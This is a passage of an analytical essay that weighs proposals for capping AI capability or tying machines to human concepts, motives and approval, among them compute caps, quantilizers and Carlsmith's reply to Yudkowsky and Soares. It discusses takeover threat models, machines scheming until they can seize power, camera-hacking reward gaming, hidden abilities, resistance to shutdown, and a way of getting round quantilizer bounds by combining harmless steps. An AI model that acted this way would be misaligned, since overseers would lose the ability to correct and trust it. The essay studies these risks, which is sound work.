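Some readers weren't satisfied, and one proposed the capacity to suffer as a better basis for moral concern, rejecting arbitrary preferences. Another then imagined an AI that suffers unless it can take the Earth apart. The first reader answered that nobody should create such an AI, and that if somebody did, others should end its existence or reprogram it. Readers also discussed how anyone would know whether something suffers, using the example of a thermostat with "too hot" and "too cold" painted on it when somebody leaves the window open. The defender of the suffering standard thought the thermostat would not suffer, but conceded that suffering is hard to recognise from outside.

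The critics seem right that it would be arbitrary to ignore a machine's suffering just because the machine isn't human. But a being can deserve moral concern without being given control. A child's pain matters as much as an adult's, for example, yet we don't let children drive. People also have a reason to stay in control that has nothing to do with species. Nobody currently has a reliable way to establish that a powerful machine's judgement deserves trust, and the machine's own assurance is weak evidence. For the same reason, a hospital would turn down a brilliant stranger who offered to run it.

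This reason could stop applying one day, while loyalty to one's own species presumably would not. Aguirre accepts that people might eventually decide to let machines run the world, if they become convinced that the machines would do it better and treat them well. The essay on bias also leaves that choice to future humans. By December 2026 people were arguing about the question in public. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi reports that many people had declared their opposition to "handoverism", or handing the future over to AI. He shares their view but doubts that it amounts to a plan, because once superintelligence exists, every known alternative to a handover looks worse in some way.

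### Which human?

If the limit depends on the overseer, somebody has to specify who the overseer is. That choice can change the limit a great deal, as Microsoft's work on medical diagnosis shows. Suleyman reports that its system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of the Case Challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, very difficult cases that the journal sets its readers. He writes that experts in the field usually pass only a low single-digit percentage, and that human doctors "max out at about 20%". The figures come from the company that built the system, but they help show what a ceiling would mean. The entries for the layperson, the hospital team and the assisted doctor are guesses.

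| Whose ability sets the limit | Highest score a ceiling would allow | What this person or group could judge |
|---|---|---|
| A layperson | Close to zero | Whether the explanation is clear, but hardly whether it is right |
| A typical specialist | A few per cent | Reasons within the specialty |
| The best doctor | About 20 per cent | More of the reasons, and some unusual ones |
| A hospital team | Probably above 20 per cent | Reasons from several specialties, given time to meet |
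| A doctor who uses the machine | 85 per cent or more | Whatever the machine can help the doctor confirm |

Nobody would limit a diagnostic system to the level of the average person (the first row), but that level can be a sensible standard elsewhere. If a bank's program refuses someone a loan, that person may need to understand the reason well enough to dispute it.

Institutions can understand more than individuals can. Griffiths treats them as one of the ways people overcome the limits of a single brain, since members can specialise and pass on what they learn. But institutions also take longer, and a committee that could understand a machine's decision may not meet until after the machine has acted. Choosing an institution as the overseer would therefore let machines make more difficult decisions but require them to act more slowly.

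The bottom row is troublesome because a ceiling at "what a person can do with the best available machines" forbids nothing, since each new machine raises it. Requiring that people be able to understand or check a machine with such help still rules something out, but somebody has to trust the help. This is progress if the helping program is easier to examine than the one it helps with, as a short proof-checking program is easier to examine than a million-line proof. If the helper is another large neural network, the doctor now has two machines to oversee.

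On the argument from oversight, the human in "human level" should be the person or body whose job is to correct the machine, with the time, training and tools they will have when they do it. This leaves open who should get that job. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants AI to be democratically accountable. Voters can't personally follow a diagnostic system any more than they can inspect a nuclear power station. Elected governments would presumably appoint inspectors, so in practice the limit would be what those inspectors could follow.

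### Machines are above and below people at once

Aguirre himself says that there is no "human level". People's abilities vary enormously at any given task, and intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine will be far above people in some and well below them in others. The examples he gave in early 2025 are out of date, but machines' abilities are still uneven in this way.

In late November 2026 thezvi, in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The same post describes AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing. The proof is an extraordinary result reported here by one blogger, and the judgement about writing is a matter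 of taste, but if both claims are roughly right, no single point on a scale describes such a system. Even two AI systems can be hard to rank against each other. A week later thezvi found OpenAI's new model, GPT 6.2 Astra, more intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness, and continued to use mostly a rival model.

This makes a general ceiling difficult to write. If the rule applies to average ability, it allows a machine that is superhuman at breaking into computers, provided the machine is bad enough at other tasks, such as writing essays. If it applies to every task separately, it bans pocket calculators, because they are better than people at arithmetic. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to choose which tasks matter, and that requires a theory of which abilities are dangerous. Given that theory, there is no obvious reason to set the limit exactly at the human level. Machines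 slightly worse than the best human hacker could still do plenty of damage, especially in large numbers.

### Ceilings that people have proposed

Trazzi and Yampolskiy take the human level most literally. They want machines with general intelligence to be no more capable than an average person, because people could lose control of a machine that greatly exceeded them. They don't expect a machine to stay at the human level by itself, since Go programs went from strong amateur play to superhuman play within a few months. They call the deliberate limiting of a machine "artificial stupidity" and suggest some figures:

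- storage of about 10 million bits (10 Mb), and never more than 10 Gb, because more might give the machine its own copy of Wikipedia;
- a working memory that holds only two or three pointers to stored items, with slower retrieval than a person's;
- artificial delays, guided by facts such as the 100 milliseconds a brain may take over a complex image.

The recommended storage limit is oddly far below the human level. They estimate that the brain can hold around 10¹⁴ bits, but they would allow a machine only 10⁷, which is ten million times less. They go this low because a machine might store knowledge much more compactly than a brain does. That is a sensible worry, but it means an engineer can't set the limit just by measuring the brain. The limit would also rule out today's large language models. A model with a billion weights would need a hundred times as much storage, even at one bit per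 weight.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that nothing guarantees the brain uses the best possible algorithms, so a machine that does no more operations per second than a brain might still think better than one. They assume that other limits, in software, will stop the machine from becoming "qualitatively superintelligent", from rebuilding its own hardware and from buying computing power online. Keeping the machine at the human level would then depend mostly on those software limits, and the article doesn't explain how to build them.

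Alan Turing suggested that a machine trying to pass for human would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Such mistakes seem counterproductive as a safety measure, because a machine that hides an ability still has it, and its overseers know less about what it can do.

Aguirre sets his ceiling far above the average person's abilities and bases it on danger. He defines full artificial general intelligence as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and notes that no human can do this. He thinks such a system would be uncontrollable if it also acted autonomously. He would object to it even if it reliably did what its owners wanted, because it could concentrate power in a few companies and provoke wars between states that feared being left behind.

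He would have governments cap computation to prevent anything beyond this level. The total computation behind any model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than any system had used when he wrote in March 2025. No model could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Regulators could adjust both limits. Computation has the advantage of being countable. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, and the chips can carry security features that report or restrict their use.

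Neither number corresponds to a human ability. Aguirre estimates that a model needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second to handle text as fast as a person, so the speed cap would let it handle text at least ten thousand times faster than a person. But he also estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would have needed about 10²⁰ operations per second to keep up with people on a set of abstract puzzles, so the same cap would hold it to roughly human speed on those.

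The caps would also allow more capable systems over time. Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition needs 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. If the most capable systems improved at that rate, they would need about a hundred times less computation after five years, and a system that takes 10²⁹ operations today would fit under the cap. He accepts that a limit on computation would then not stay useful for very long, and describes computation as a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk.

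Aguirre therefore adds a rule about the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of systems that are high in all three would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not at fault. A developer could avoid this by showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it comes with good enough guarantees of control. This part of the proposal fits the argument from oversight best. It leaves room for narrow programs such as AlphaFold, which used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He warns that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because pushing one very far tends to raise the others.

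Companies have adopted a computing cap before, for commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited the size of the models Microsoft could train. Suleyman called that "a big limitation" for a company of its scale, and in November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team as the restriction ended. So companies can agree to such a limit and follow it, at least for a while, but they may be eager to end it.

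The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement sets no numerical limit on capability. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

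The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The word "most" is a weak point because machines' abilities are so uneven. A system could beat everybody at designing weapons and breaking into computers and remain legal because it lost to people at more than half the tasks on some list. The threshold is also easy to misread. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained the term as AI "vastly more capable than humans", and a ban based on that definition would permit a good deal more.

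The signatories give different reasons. The actor Stephen Fry says that people could neither understand nor control such a power. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wants scientists to first work out how to build systems that cannot harm people, and wants the public to have more say. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. On his reading, developers must produce evidence of safety before they go past the human level.

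The condition about public support would rule out even a perfectly controllable superintelligence if people didn't want it. In the institute's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to be counting everyone outside the 5 per cent who support today's unregulated development, a more generous reading of the poll.

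Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" puts no ceiling on ability within a field. He limits autonomy and breadth because nobody he has met can tell him how to contain or align a system that keeps getting smarter than people. He adds that every company and government that built such a system would have to succeed at this continuously. In September 2026 he wrote that Microsoft would "happily trade some autonomy for control", according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'*. He later sounded firmer, telling Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

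His medical system fits this description well. His first example, an AI companion that he promises will help everyone learn, act and be productive, doesn't fit because it isn't narrow. The limits on its autonomy would have to provide nearly all the protection. He also admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, so a company that keeps to its own limits could lose to one that has none.

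The latest proposal starts above the human level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, and to put safeguards in place before each step up. How high each step goes would depend on the safeguards rather than on how clever people are compared with the machine. People's judgment would still matter, because somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the next step.

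## Do safe machines need human-like values and motives?

Cheung argued against the likeness standard on the grounds that resemblance to people holds machines back. Someone who cares more about safety than ability might accept that limitation, and there are two arguments for doing so. The first is that people care only about things they can grasp, so a machine should act only through those things. The second is that a machine with alien motives would sooner or later cause a disaster.

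### Variables that people could care about

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025), a post on the web forum LessWrong, starts from the claim that, by default, people care only about variables they could easily comprehend or influence. A variable here is anything that can change, such as the position of a ball or the number of stones in a pile. The post gives two reasons for the claim. The first is that nobody could have come to value something too hard to grasp or affect. The second is that new values grow out of older ones, as a subtle idea of fairness grows out of a simple one.

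People can understand a thing if they can follow how it normally behaves, even if they don't know what it consists of. Cave dwellers could easily make more stone knives, though they had never heard of the quantum waves that the knives were made of.

Q Home would rank all variables by how easy they are to follow, based on a few chosen properties. A green ball, for example, is easy to follow if it moves slowly, moves continuously instead of teleporting, changes direction smoothly and doesn't have countless parts. Variables with the most such properties form a class V₁, those with somewhat fewer form V₂, and so on down to Vₙ, without big jumps between neighbouring classes. Actions get a similar ranking, from A₁ to Aₙ, and a variable is easy to influence if it changes along with a simple action. Q Home calls this definition incomplete.

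For diamonds, the ranking puts images of them and the lumps of atoms that people call diamonds near the top. Single atoms inside a diamond rank lower because they are so small, and the photons that bounce off it rank lower still because they are so fast. Quantum entanglements between the diamond's atoms and those of other objects come last. People do seem to care about these things in roughly that order.

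A machine could use the ranking to tell acceptable effects from unacceptable ones. Suppose somebody asks it to make all cars pink. It could paint them, and people can easily follow spots of paint. It could also steer individual water droplets in the air to make every car look pink. Q Home would rule this out by default because single droplets rank much lower.

The same approach applies to side effects. It is fine for people to notice that their cars are pink, since recognising an object is a familiar process, but not for the shade of pink to have strange subliminal effects on their minds. This helps with an old difficulty in designing cautious machines. A machine told simply to change as little as possible might paint the cars and then stop the owners from noticing.

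*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* also applies the ranking to cheating. A superintelligent robot is rewarded when cameras record it piling up stones. It can walk around and pick up stones, which are movements anybody can follow. It can also hack the cameras and feed them fake video, but that requires manipulating much more complicated variables. A robot that keeps to the simple variables has to collect real stones. If somebody else hacks the cameras, picking up stones stops affecting the reward, and the robot can notice this and report it. People could also grant exceptions, for instance if the robot has to hack an enemy's cameras to get the enemy's stones.

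The example works only if cheating is more complicated than honest work, and often it isn't. The robot could hold a large photograph of a stone pile in front of the lens. A photograph is solid, slow and easy to move, so it should rank about as high as a stone. Q Home assumes that the people who choose the robot's measure of success are at least minimally competent, and a competent engineer might place the cameras so that the trick fails. But then the engineer's foresight, rather than the ranking, prevents the cheating.

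### Friends, food and the price of paint

Several readers of the post doubted that people care only about what they can grasp. The commenter TsviBT gave friendship as a counterexample, because nobody fully comprehends a friend's mind and we value friends partly for their ability to surprise us. Fun also depends on novelty. Q Home answered that when people seem to value something incomprehensible, they really value some comprehensible property of it. For example, if a program produces random-looking numbers, people may be unable to care about the exact number it holds at a given moment, but they can easily want others not to tamper with the program, however it works. Q Home thinks caring about a friend is similar.

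This is a good answer if the machine only has to leave people alone, since it can avoid interfering with a friendship without understanding what friendship is. TsviBT objected that this account treats a "value" as only what somebody happens to want in the short term. A machine capable of killing everybody would have to do some novel thinking, and human values would have to keep guiding its behavior as its concepts changed.

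Another commenter, Davidmanheim, objected that judging a thing is not the same as comprehending it. For thousands of years, people chose food they liked and improved their cooking without knowing anything about the chemistry of food or the brain. Q Home replied that whatever in the brain produces such judgements can count as part of a person's ability to comprehend. Wanting food that tastes good is also a simple wish, even if explaining why certain chemicals taste good is complicated.

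That reply saves the principle but makes it harder to apply. If an instant verdict on a sauce or a painting counts as comprehension, then the few properties the machine was going to measure, such as speed and smoothness, no longer capture how easy something is to comprehend. Q Home admits the conflict but doesn't think it defeats the proposal, because a machine needs to know very little about people's tastes to avoid killing them, seeking power over them or tampering with their brains. That seems right for the worst outcomes, but it leaves out many ordinary ways a machine could make life worse.

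Charlie Steiner's objections would probably worry an engineer most. An action that is simple by a machine's measure may be complicated by a human one. Which actions count as simple may also change with technology. Pink paint seems simple because shops sell it, but Steiner suggests that a machine starting with no technology could probably learn to manipulate people before it could recreate a paint company's supply chain. And if being easy to obtain makes something simple, the machine will switch from paint to holograms as soon as holograms are cheap.

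Q Home replied that the scale would start from whatever people find easy, and that people could let the machine spend more when the simpler method is more expensive. Making paint might involve complicated processes, but the machine could keep those away from people.

The scheme assumes a machine whose concepts are written in a special language, so that people can measure how complicated each one is. Q Home acknowledges this and doesn't know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks. For now, the principle is a way to think about which side effects people would object to, and nobody can build it into a current system.

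### What the ants would have wanted

If somebody overcame these difficulties and built a machine that acted only through present human concepts, its owners might still be disappointed. The computer scientist Conitzer gives one reason in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants had aligned humans with their interests, so that people did what the ants wanted in terms of the ants' own concepts. He assumes that the technique works and asks only whether the result would be good for the ants. The chapter answers through seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans.

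| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Nobody studies disease, and colonies die out for no known reason |
| 2 | Anything that leads to the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Humans farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and spear them |
| 3 | Study the world in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
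| 4 | Tell the ants what they have learned, but not intervene | The ants learn where food is, but can't understand infection |
| 5 | Act on their knowledge, in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| 6 | Anything that leaves "sacred concepts" such as the Ant Hill unchanged | Humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, which must stay on Earth |
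| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council argues about what that is and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

The humans in the first memoir serve the ants loyally and never do any science, because ants don't want it. The fifth memoir is closer to Q Home's proposal, in which a machine may know more than people do but has to act through means they can understand. The forbidden antifungal is a difficult case for that proposal because a medicine has to work inside the patient, while a factory can keep its complicated processes away from people.

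Q Home gives a partial answer using the example of a patient who knows nothing about how the body works. The patient can still understand a doctor who says that they will die unless some incomprehensible thing is changed, and can see what is wrong with a doctor who wants to change it without having considered whether that is necessary. So a person can sensibly agree to a treatment without understanding it, provided the doctor is honest. Conitzer's ants can't do even this, because the humans can tell them very little beyond where food and predators are.

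Frozen concepts can deprive people of a great deal, even if people are less limited than ants. A machine limited to the concepts of 1800 might have cleared away foul-smelling rubbish to prevent disease, but it could not have given anybody an antibiotic. People in 1800 wanted to survive infections, but they had no concepts for the best means of doing so. A rule that ties a machine to people's present concepts can therefore stop it from serving their present values.

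Q Home's proposal is less rigid than that. A reader, TristanTrim, suggested that people might improve their own minds and come to care about more complicated things. Q Home replied that the principle only has to be true of current values. It is meant for machines that carry out limited tasks, not to dictate what people should care about. Somebody would then have to keep widening the range of things the machine may use as people learn more.

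The other extreme doesn't give the ants what they want either. In the last memoir, the humans may use everything they know, but the ants no longer have any real say. Conitzer doubts there is always a fact about what ants would want if they understood modern physics, because an ant that understood it would be a different creature. If the council stopped guessing and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

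The comparison may exaggerate how helpless people would be. They have language and science, and with time and help they might understand a cleverer machine well enough to contribute to its decisions. Conitzer sees no reason to be confident of this, and points out that after a century people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But physicists use quantum theory successfully without that intuition, so people can evidently judge some results that baffle them. Conitzer also accepts that many researchers have more modest machines in mind, for which the usual approaches to alignment may be suitable.

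### Would a machine arrive at human concepts anyway?

Requiring machines to have human-like concepts would impose very little burden if capable machines came to share those concepts on their own. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts for reasoning about the world. For example, almost anything that has to find its way through a forest would benefit from a concept of a tree.

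The hypothesis allows for natural concepts that people don't yet have. In one version that Q Home quotes, people will pick up a new concept when they come across the thing it describes, unless the concept is too complex for a human brain. Those exceptions are the cases that trouble Conitzer. Q Home's own principle doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because concepts could be unique to people and still refer to things that are fairly simple to define. "Easy to move by hand" may not be a concept that every mind would form, but an AI with a mechanical hand would probably form it.

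*Natural Latents* (2025) treats the question mathematically. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about everything they can observe, but each explains the observations with its own hidden variables, or latents. Their agreement doesn't guarantee shared concepts, because models with completely different internal structures can make the same predictions. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a version of this problem famous. The paper gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latents are a function of the other's, so that translation between them is possible.

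The two conditions are roughly that, once you know the latent, one part of the observations doesn't help you predict another, and that you can work out the latent without relying on any particular part. The bias of a coin is an example. If you know the bias, the first thousand tosses don't help you predict the next thousand, and you could estimate the bias well from either batch. The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. Human values may be a harder case, since different samples of human opinion about fairness could easily lead to different concepts of it.

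There is also some evidence from neural networks. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a narrower "Aristotelian" view, that networks converge only on which items lie closest to each other.

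*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that networks converged on how items relate to each other, across the whole representation and not just between close neighbours, but much less on exact distances. Two maps of an underground railway can similarly agree on which stations are connected but disagree on the distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace part of the disagreement over convergence to a statistical correction that can make wider convergence disappear, and they regard the question as open.

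This debate is about how similar networks are to each other. They could all agree and still differ from people.

### How closely machine concepts match human ones

Language models seem to associate abstract concepts with different things than people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the associations that people and 21 models made with the same abstract concepts, sorting them into categories such as sensory and social. On average, the models mentioned sensory and social matters about as often as people did, but often for different concepts. The models shared a pattern of their own, and the answers of all 21 correlated with human answers far less than people's answers correlate with each other. Model size did not explain the gap.

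*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with models on whole sentences in two ways. The simpler one correlates their judgements of the sentences directly. The other, representational similarity analysis, checks whether pairs of sentences that are similar for people are also similar for the model. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no match.

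| Sentences, in the second of two studies | Model | Correlation with people on the similarity analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible sentences | GPT | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Sensible sentences | Gemma and Mistral | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Sarcasm and Gen Z slang | All models | 0.55 to 0.75 |

People matched each other more closely than the models matched people. The models also came considerably closer to people in the direct comparison than in the similarity analysis, so a model can give humanlike answers while relating the sentences to each other differently than people do. The strongest model in the study was GPT-4, from 2023, and newer models may do better.

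Word associations give a similar impression. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared networks of associated words built from human and machine answers, and the two kinds of network shared fewer than half of their words.

These results suggest that machines only partly share human concepts, and the overlap may be smallest for the abstract concepts that a safe machine most needs, such as honesty and consent. But the tests measure associations and similarities, not whether a machine applies a concept correctly when it acts. A model might connect honesty with different things than people do and still recognise a lie as reliably as they can.

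### The argument from alien motives

A machine with every human concept could still have terrible goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that anything like today's methods will produce machines with disastrous motives. In his essay on how human-like safe motives need to be, Carlsmith takes their central argument to have three premises.

1. Anything like current techniques will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange, alien drives, which happen to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
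2. What these AIs want most is a world that people would consider basically worthless.
3. Superintelligent AIs of this kind will be able to take over the world and turn it into what they want.

The conclusion is that building superintelligent AI in this way would lead to a takeover and a worthless world.

Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it uses human concepts, whether or not any human being has that motive. A machine that cared only about making paperclips would have a human-like motive, as long as it understood "paperclip" the way people do. A human-like motive can therefore be terrible, so the second premise doesn't depend only on how alien the machine's concepts are.

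Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible but not certain. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use condoms. Carlsmith objects that evolution could not make our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. By contrast, language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early enough for later training to use them. Even so, a machine may know what honesty is and not care about it.

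He also complains that many people count every bizarre incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the far more common good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This is partly fair, but good behaviour is weak evidence if a power-seeking machine would also behave well until it had a chance to take power. Carlsmith worries about such scheming too, but treats it as a separate problem. In 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, he wrote that misbehaving AIs had mostly pursued recognisable aims, such as finishing a task or surviving, and that this could change fast.

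### A ruler or an assistant

In his main reply, Carlsmith assumes that the machine's motives really are alien. How much this matters depends on the machine's job. If it will rule the world and pursue its goals as hard as it can, a small mistake in those goals may be fatal, because the best possible world by a slightly wrong standard may be worthless by the right one. Yudkowsky calls a machine that people could trust in this role a "sovereign". Carlsmith doesn't think anybody should try to build one. He would rather have machines that follow instructions safely, which includes letting people shut them down or change their values.

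The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover implies that human-like values wouldn't prevent one. Even a machine with exactly the right long-term goals would have a reason to seize power, because it could do more good if it were in charge. The future might turn out well, but people would have lost control of it. An assistant needs to reject certain actions reliably, but it doesn't need perfect goals.

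If a machine has alien motives, it will behave strangely in some situations that its training didn't cover. This leads to disaster only if the machine could seize power in one of those situations and does so. Carlsmith thinks the book skips from strange behaviour to seizing power. He compares the machine with programs that recognise cats in photographs. People can construct images that fool such a program but wouldn't fool a human, so the program evidently doesn't recognise cats the way people do. It can still be reliable enough on new photographs to be useful.

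He makes the same point with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. A machine that cares about schmonesty may still refuse to lie to gain power, if that isn't one of the cases where the two differ. People's ideas of honesty also differ. Bob and Sally may disagree about far-fetched examples, but someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation needn't expect Bob to lie in it.

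Small differences between human and machine concepts matter more when the machine tries to maximise something. If its concept of a cat is slightly off, the most cat-like image it can produce may look very odd, but the same error matters much less when it sorts ordinary photographs. Carlsmith hopes that a machine will use honesty as a filter, rejecting any action that would be a lie, rather than try to minimise the number of lies in the world. Such a machine would refuse to lie now even if its refusal led it to tell five lies later.

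This is a good objection to the claim that alien motives make disaster nearly certain, but it is less reassuring about machines that pursue difficult goals. A program that sorts photographs doesn't search for images that would fool it, but a machine with a goal searches through many possible actions, and some of them may get around its rules. For example, it might refuse to lie but find a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith regards this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. He notes that it would also arise for a machine with perfectly human ideals of honesty and virtue, so a standard of human likeness wouldn't solve it. The other problem is giving a rule enough weight that the machine won't break it when a lot is at stake, but not so much that the machine becomes too cautious to be useful.

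Carlsmith concedes that alien motives are harder to predict than human-like ones. If engineers knew that a program recognised cats exactly as people do, they could guess its answer by looking at the picture. With an alien program they have to rely on tests, and nobody can safely test what a powerful machine does with a real opportunity to take over. He therefore wants developers to test each machine thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it any dangerous options.

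Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent machine would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but avoidable. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives in machines smarter than people, and hopes that earlier, weaker machines will help researchers find a better method.

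### Human motives come with human faults

More human motives would be easier to guess, but they wouldn't necessarily be safer. Carlsmith observes that people generally resist anyone who tries to kill or brainwash them, whereas the machine he wants has to accept shutdown and changes to its values. A language model trained on human writing might react to its situation as a person would, and a person might well resent that others could copy, retrain and switch them off at will. Few people would trust another human with unlimited power. If slightly wrong values are fatal in an all-powerful machine, we should expect trouble from an all-powerful person too, since people's values also differ.

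The case for human-like concepts is therefore stronger than the case for human-like motives. When a machine shares people's concepts, they can instruct it in ordinary words and better predict how it will respond. They gain much less from a machine that shares their ambition or fear of death. A machine that understands exactly what people mean by "stop" and has no wish of its own to continue will be less like a person and easier to correct.

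## Limiting machines to what people would do or approve

A machine's concepts and motives are hard to inspect, so it may be easier to set limits on what it does. Researchers have turned the approval standard into exact rules in four ways. The machine can copy a person, pick the best of the actions a person might take, be penalised for departing from human behaviour, or act on a person's advance approval. All four depend on people, who sometimes behave badly or reject good ideas. Long tasks are also a challenge for all four, because many ordinary-looking steps can add up to something no person would do.

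### Copying a person

In imitation learning, engineers record what a person does in many situations and train a machine to predict that person's next action. The machine then does what it predicts the person would do. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), counts the first stage of training a language model as a kind of imitation learning, because the model learns to predict human writing word by word.

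A perfect imitator would be exactly as capable as the human demonstrator and, in the same situations, just as dangerous. People therefore expect imitation to limit both ability and risk, although machines sometimes surpass their human examples. How well it limits risk depends on how the demonstrator behaves. If loan officers discriminate, a machine that copies them will discriminate too, possibly in every branch of the bank at once. Imitation protects better against extreme acts, such as disabling a power grid, because hardly any demonstrator commits them.

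Real imitators also make mistakes, and these matter more in long tasks. Suppose an imitator has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of doing something its demonstrator wouldn't. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 63 per cent. That mistake may put the machine in a situation its demonstrator never faced, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another.

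A good step that looks bad to people simply doesn't happen. An imitator of most chess players would miss AlphaZero's queen retreat, for example.

### Picking the best of what a person might do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule that allows some improvement on human behaviour but limits the risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market. If the machine looks for the most profitable plan, it will choose that plan even if it also causes a crash.

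A quantilizer starts from a base policy, a trusted pattern of behaviour that gives each possible action a probability. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1, it follows the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action.

The limit on risk follows in a few lines. The actions that remain had a total probability of q under the base policy, so the quantilizer must divide each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. Its probability P(a) of taking any action is therefore at most p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

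expected harm = Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base policy.

Nobody needs to know what c is. Suppose the base policy leads to disaster once in a million times, and q is 0.01. The probability of disaster is then at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. The probability reaches that level only if every disastrous action is among the top 1 per cent, which could happen if extreme plans score well. A machine that always took the highest-scoring action might choose a disastrous action every time.

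If people want this guarantee for every possible kind of harm, no other rule scores better. Under the guarantee, no action can have a probability above p(a)/q, so a machine does best by giving the top actions exactly that probability. A machine can also easily approximate the rule by drawing 100 actions from the base policy and taking the best. The chance that any of the 100 is disastrous is again at most one in 10,000.

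*When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, explains why a human base policy is useful here. Whoever writes the scoring rule may forget to penalise some mistakes, but probably not the ones they often make themselves. The scoring rule can therefore deal with common mistakes, and the base policy makes the forgotten ones rare.

The guarantee is worthless if people often cause a harm that the scoring rule doesn't count. At a base rate of one in 50, with q = 0.01, the upper bound on the harm's probability is 2, but no probability can exceed 1 anyway. Ordinary actions can also combine large risks with large benefits, as when surgeons lose some patients but save many more. A quantilizer that scored operations only by their speed could make deaths up to 100 times as common without keeping the benefits.

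Somebody also has to supply the base policy. A language model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate, but human writing includes stories about machines that trick their makers, and a search for the best plans may turn up a plan like theirs. A model that predicted a particular person perfectly might assign nearly all the probability to one action, which would leave almost nothing to choose from. Farquhar and colleagues add that it is hard to decide how small q should be.

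The guarantee is weaker for long tasks. If the machine applies the rule separately to each decision, the factors of 1/q multiply. With q = 0.01, three decisions can make a harmful combination up to a million times more likely, so a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance could become certain.

Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base policy. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The trader could write destructive software this way, even though each trade, taken alone, is an ordinary one that the coin toss could have produced.

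Applying the rule once, to a whole plan, restores the original bound. But the machine then makes only one selection for the entire task, so it can improve on human behaviour much less. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the resulting policy, but it assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. The trading program would violate that assumption, since all its harm comes from the combination of steps.

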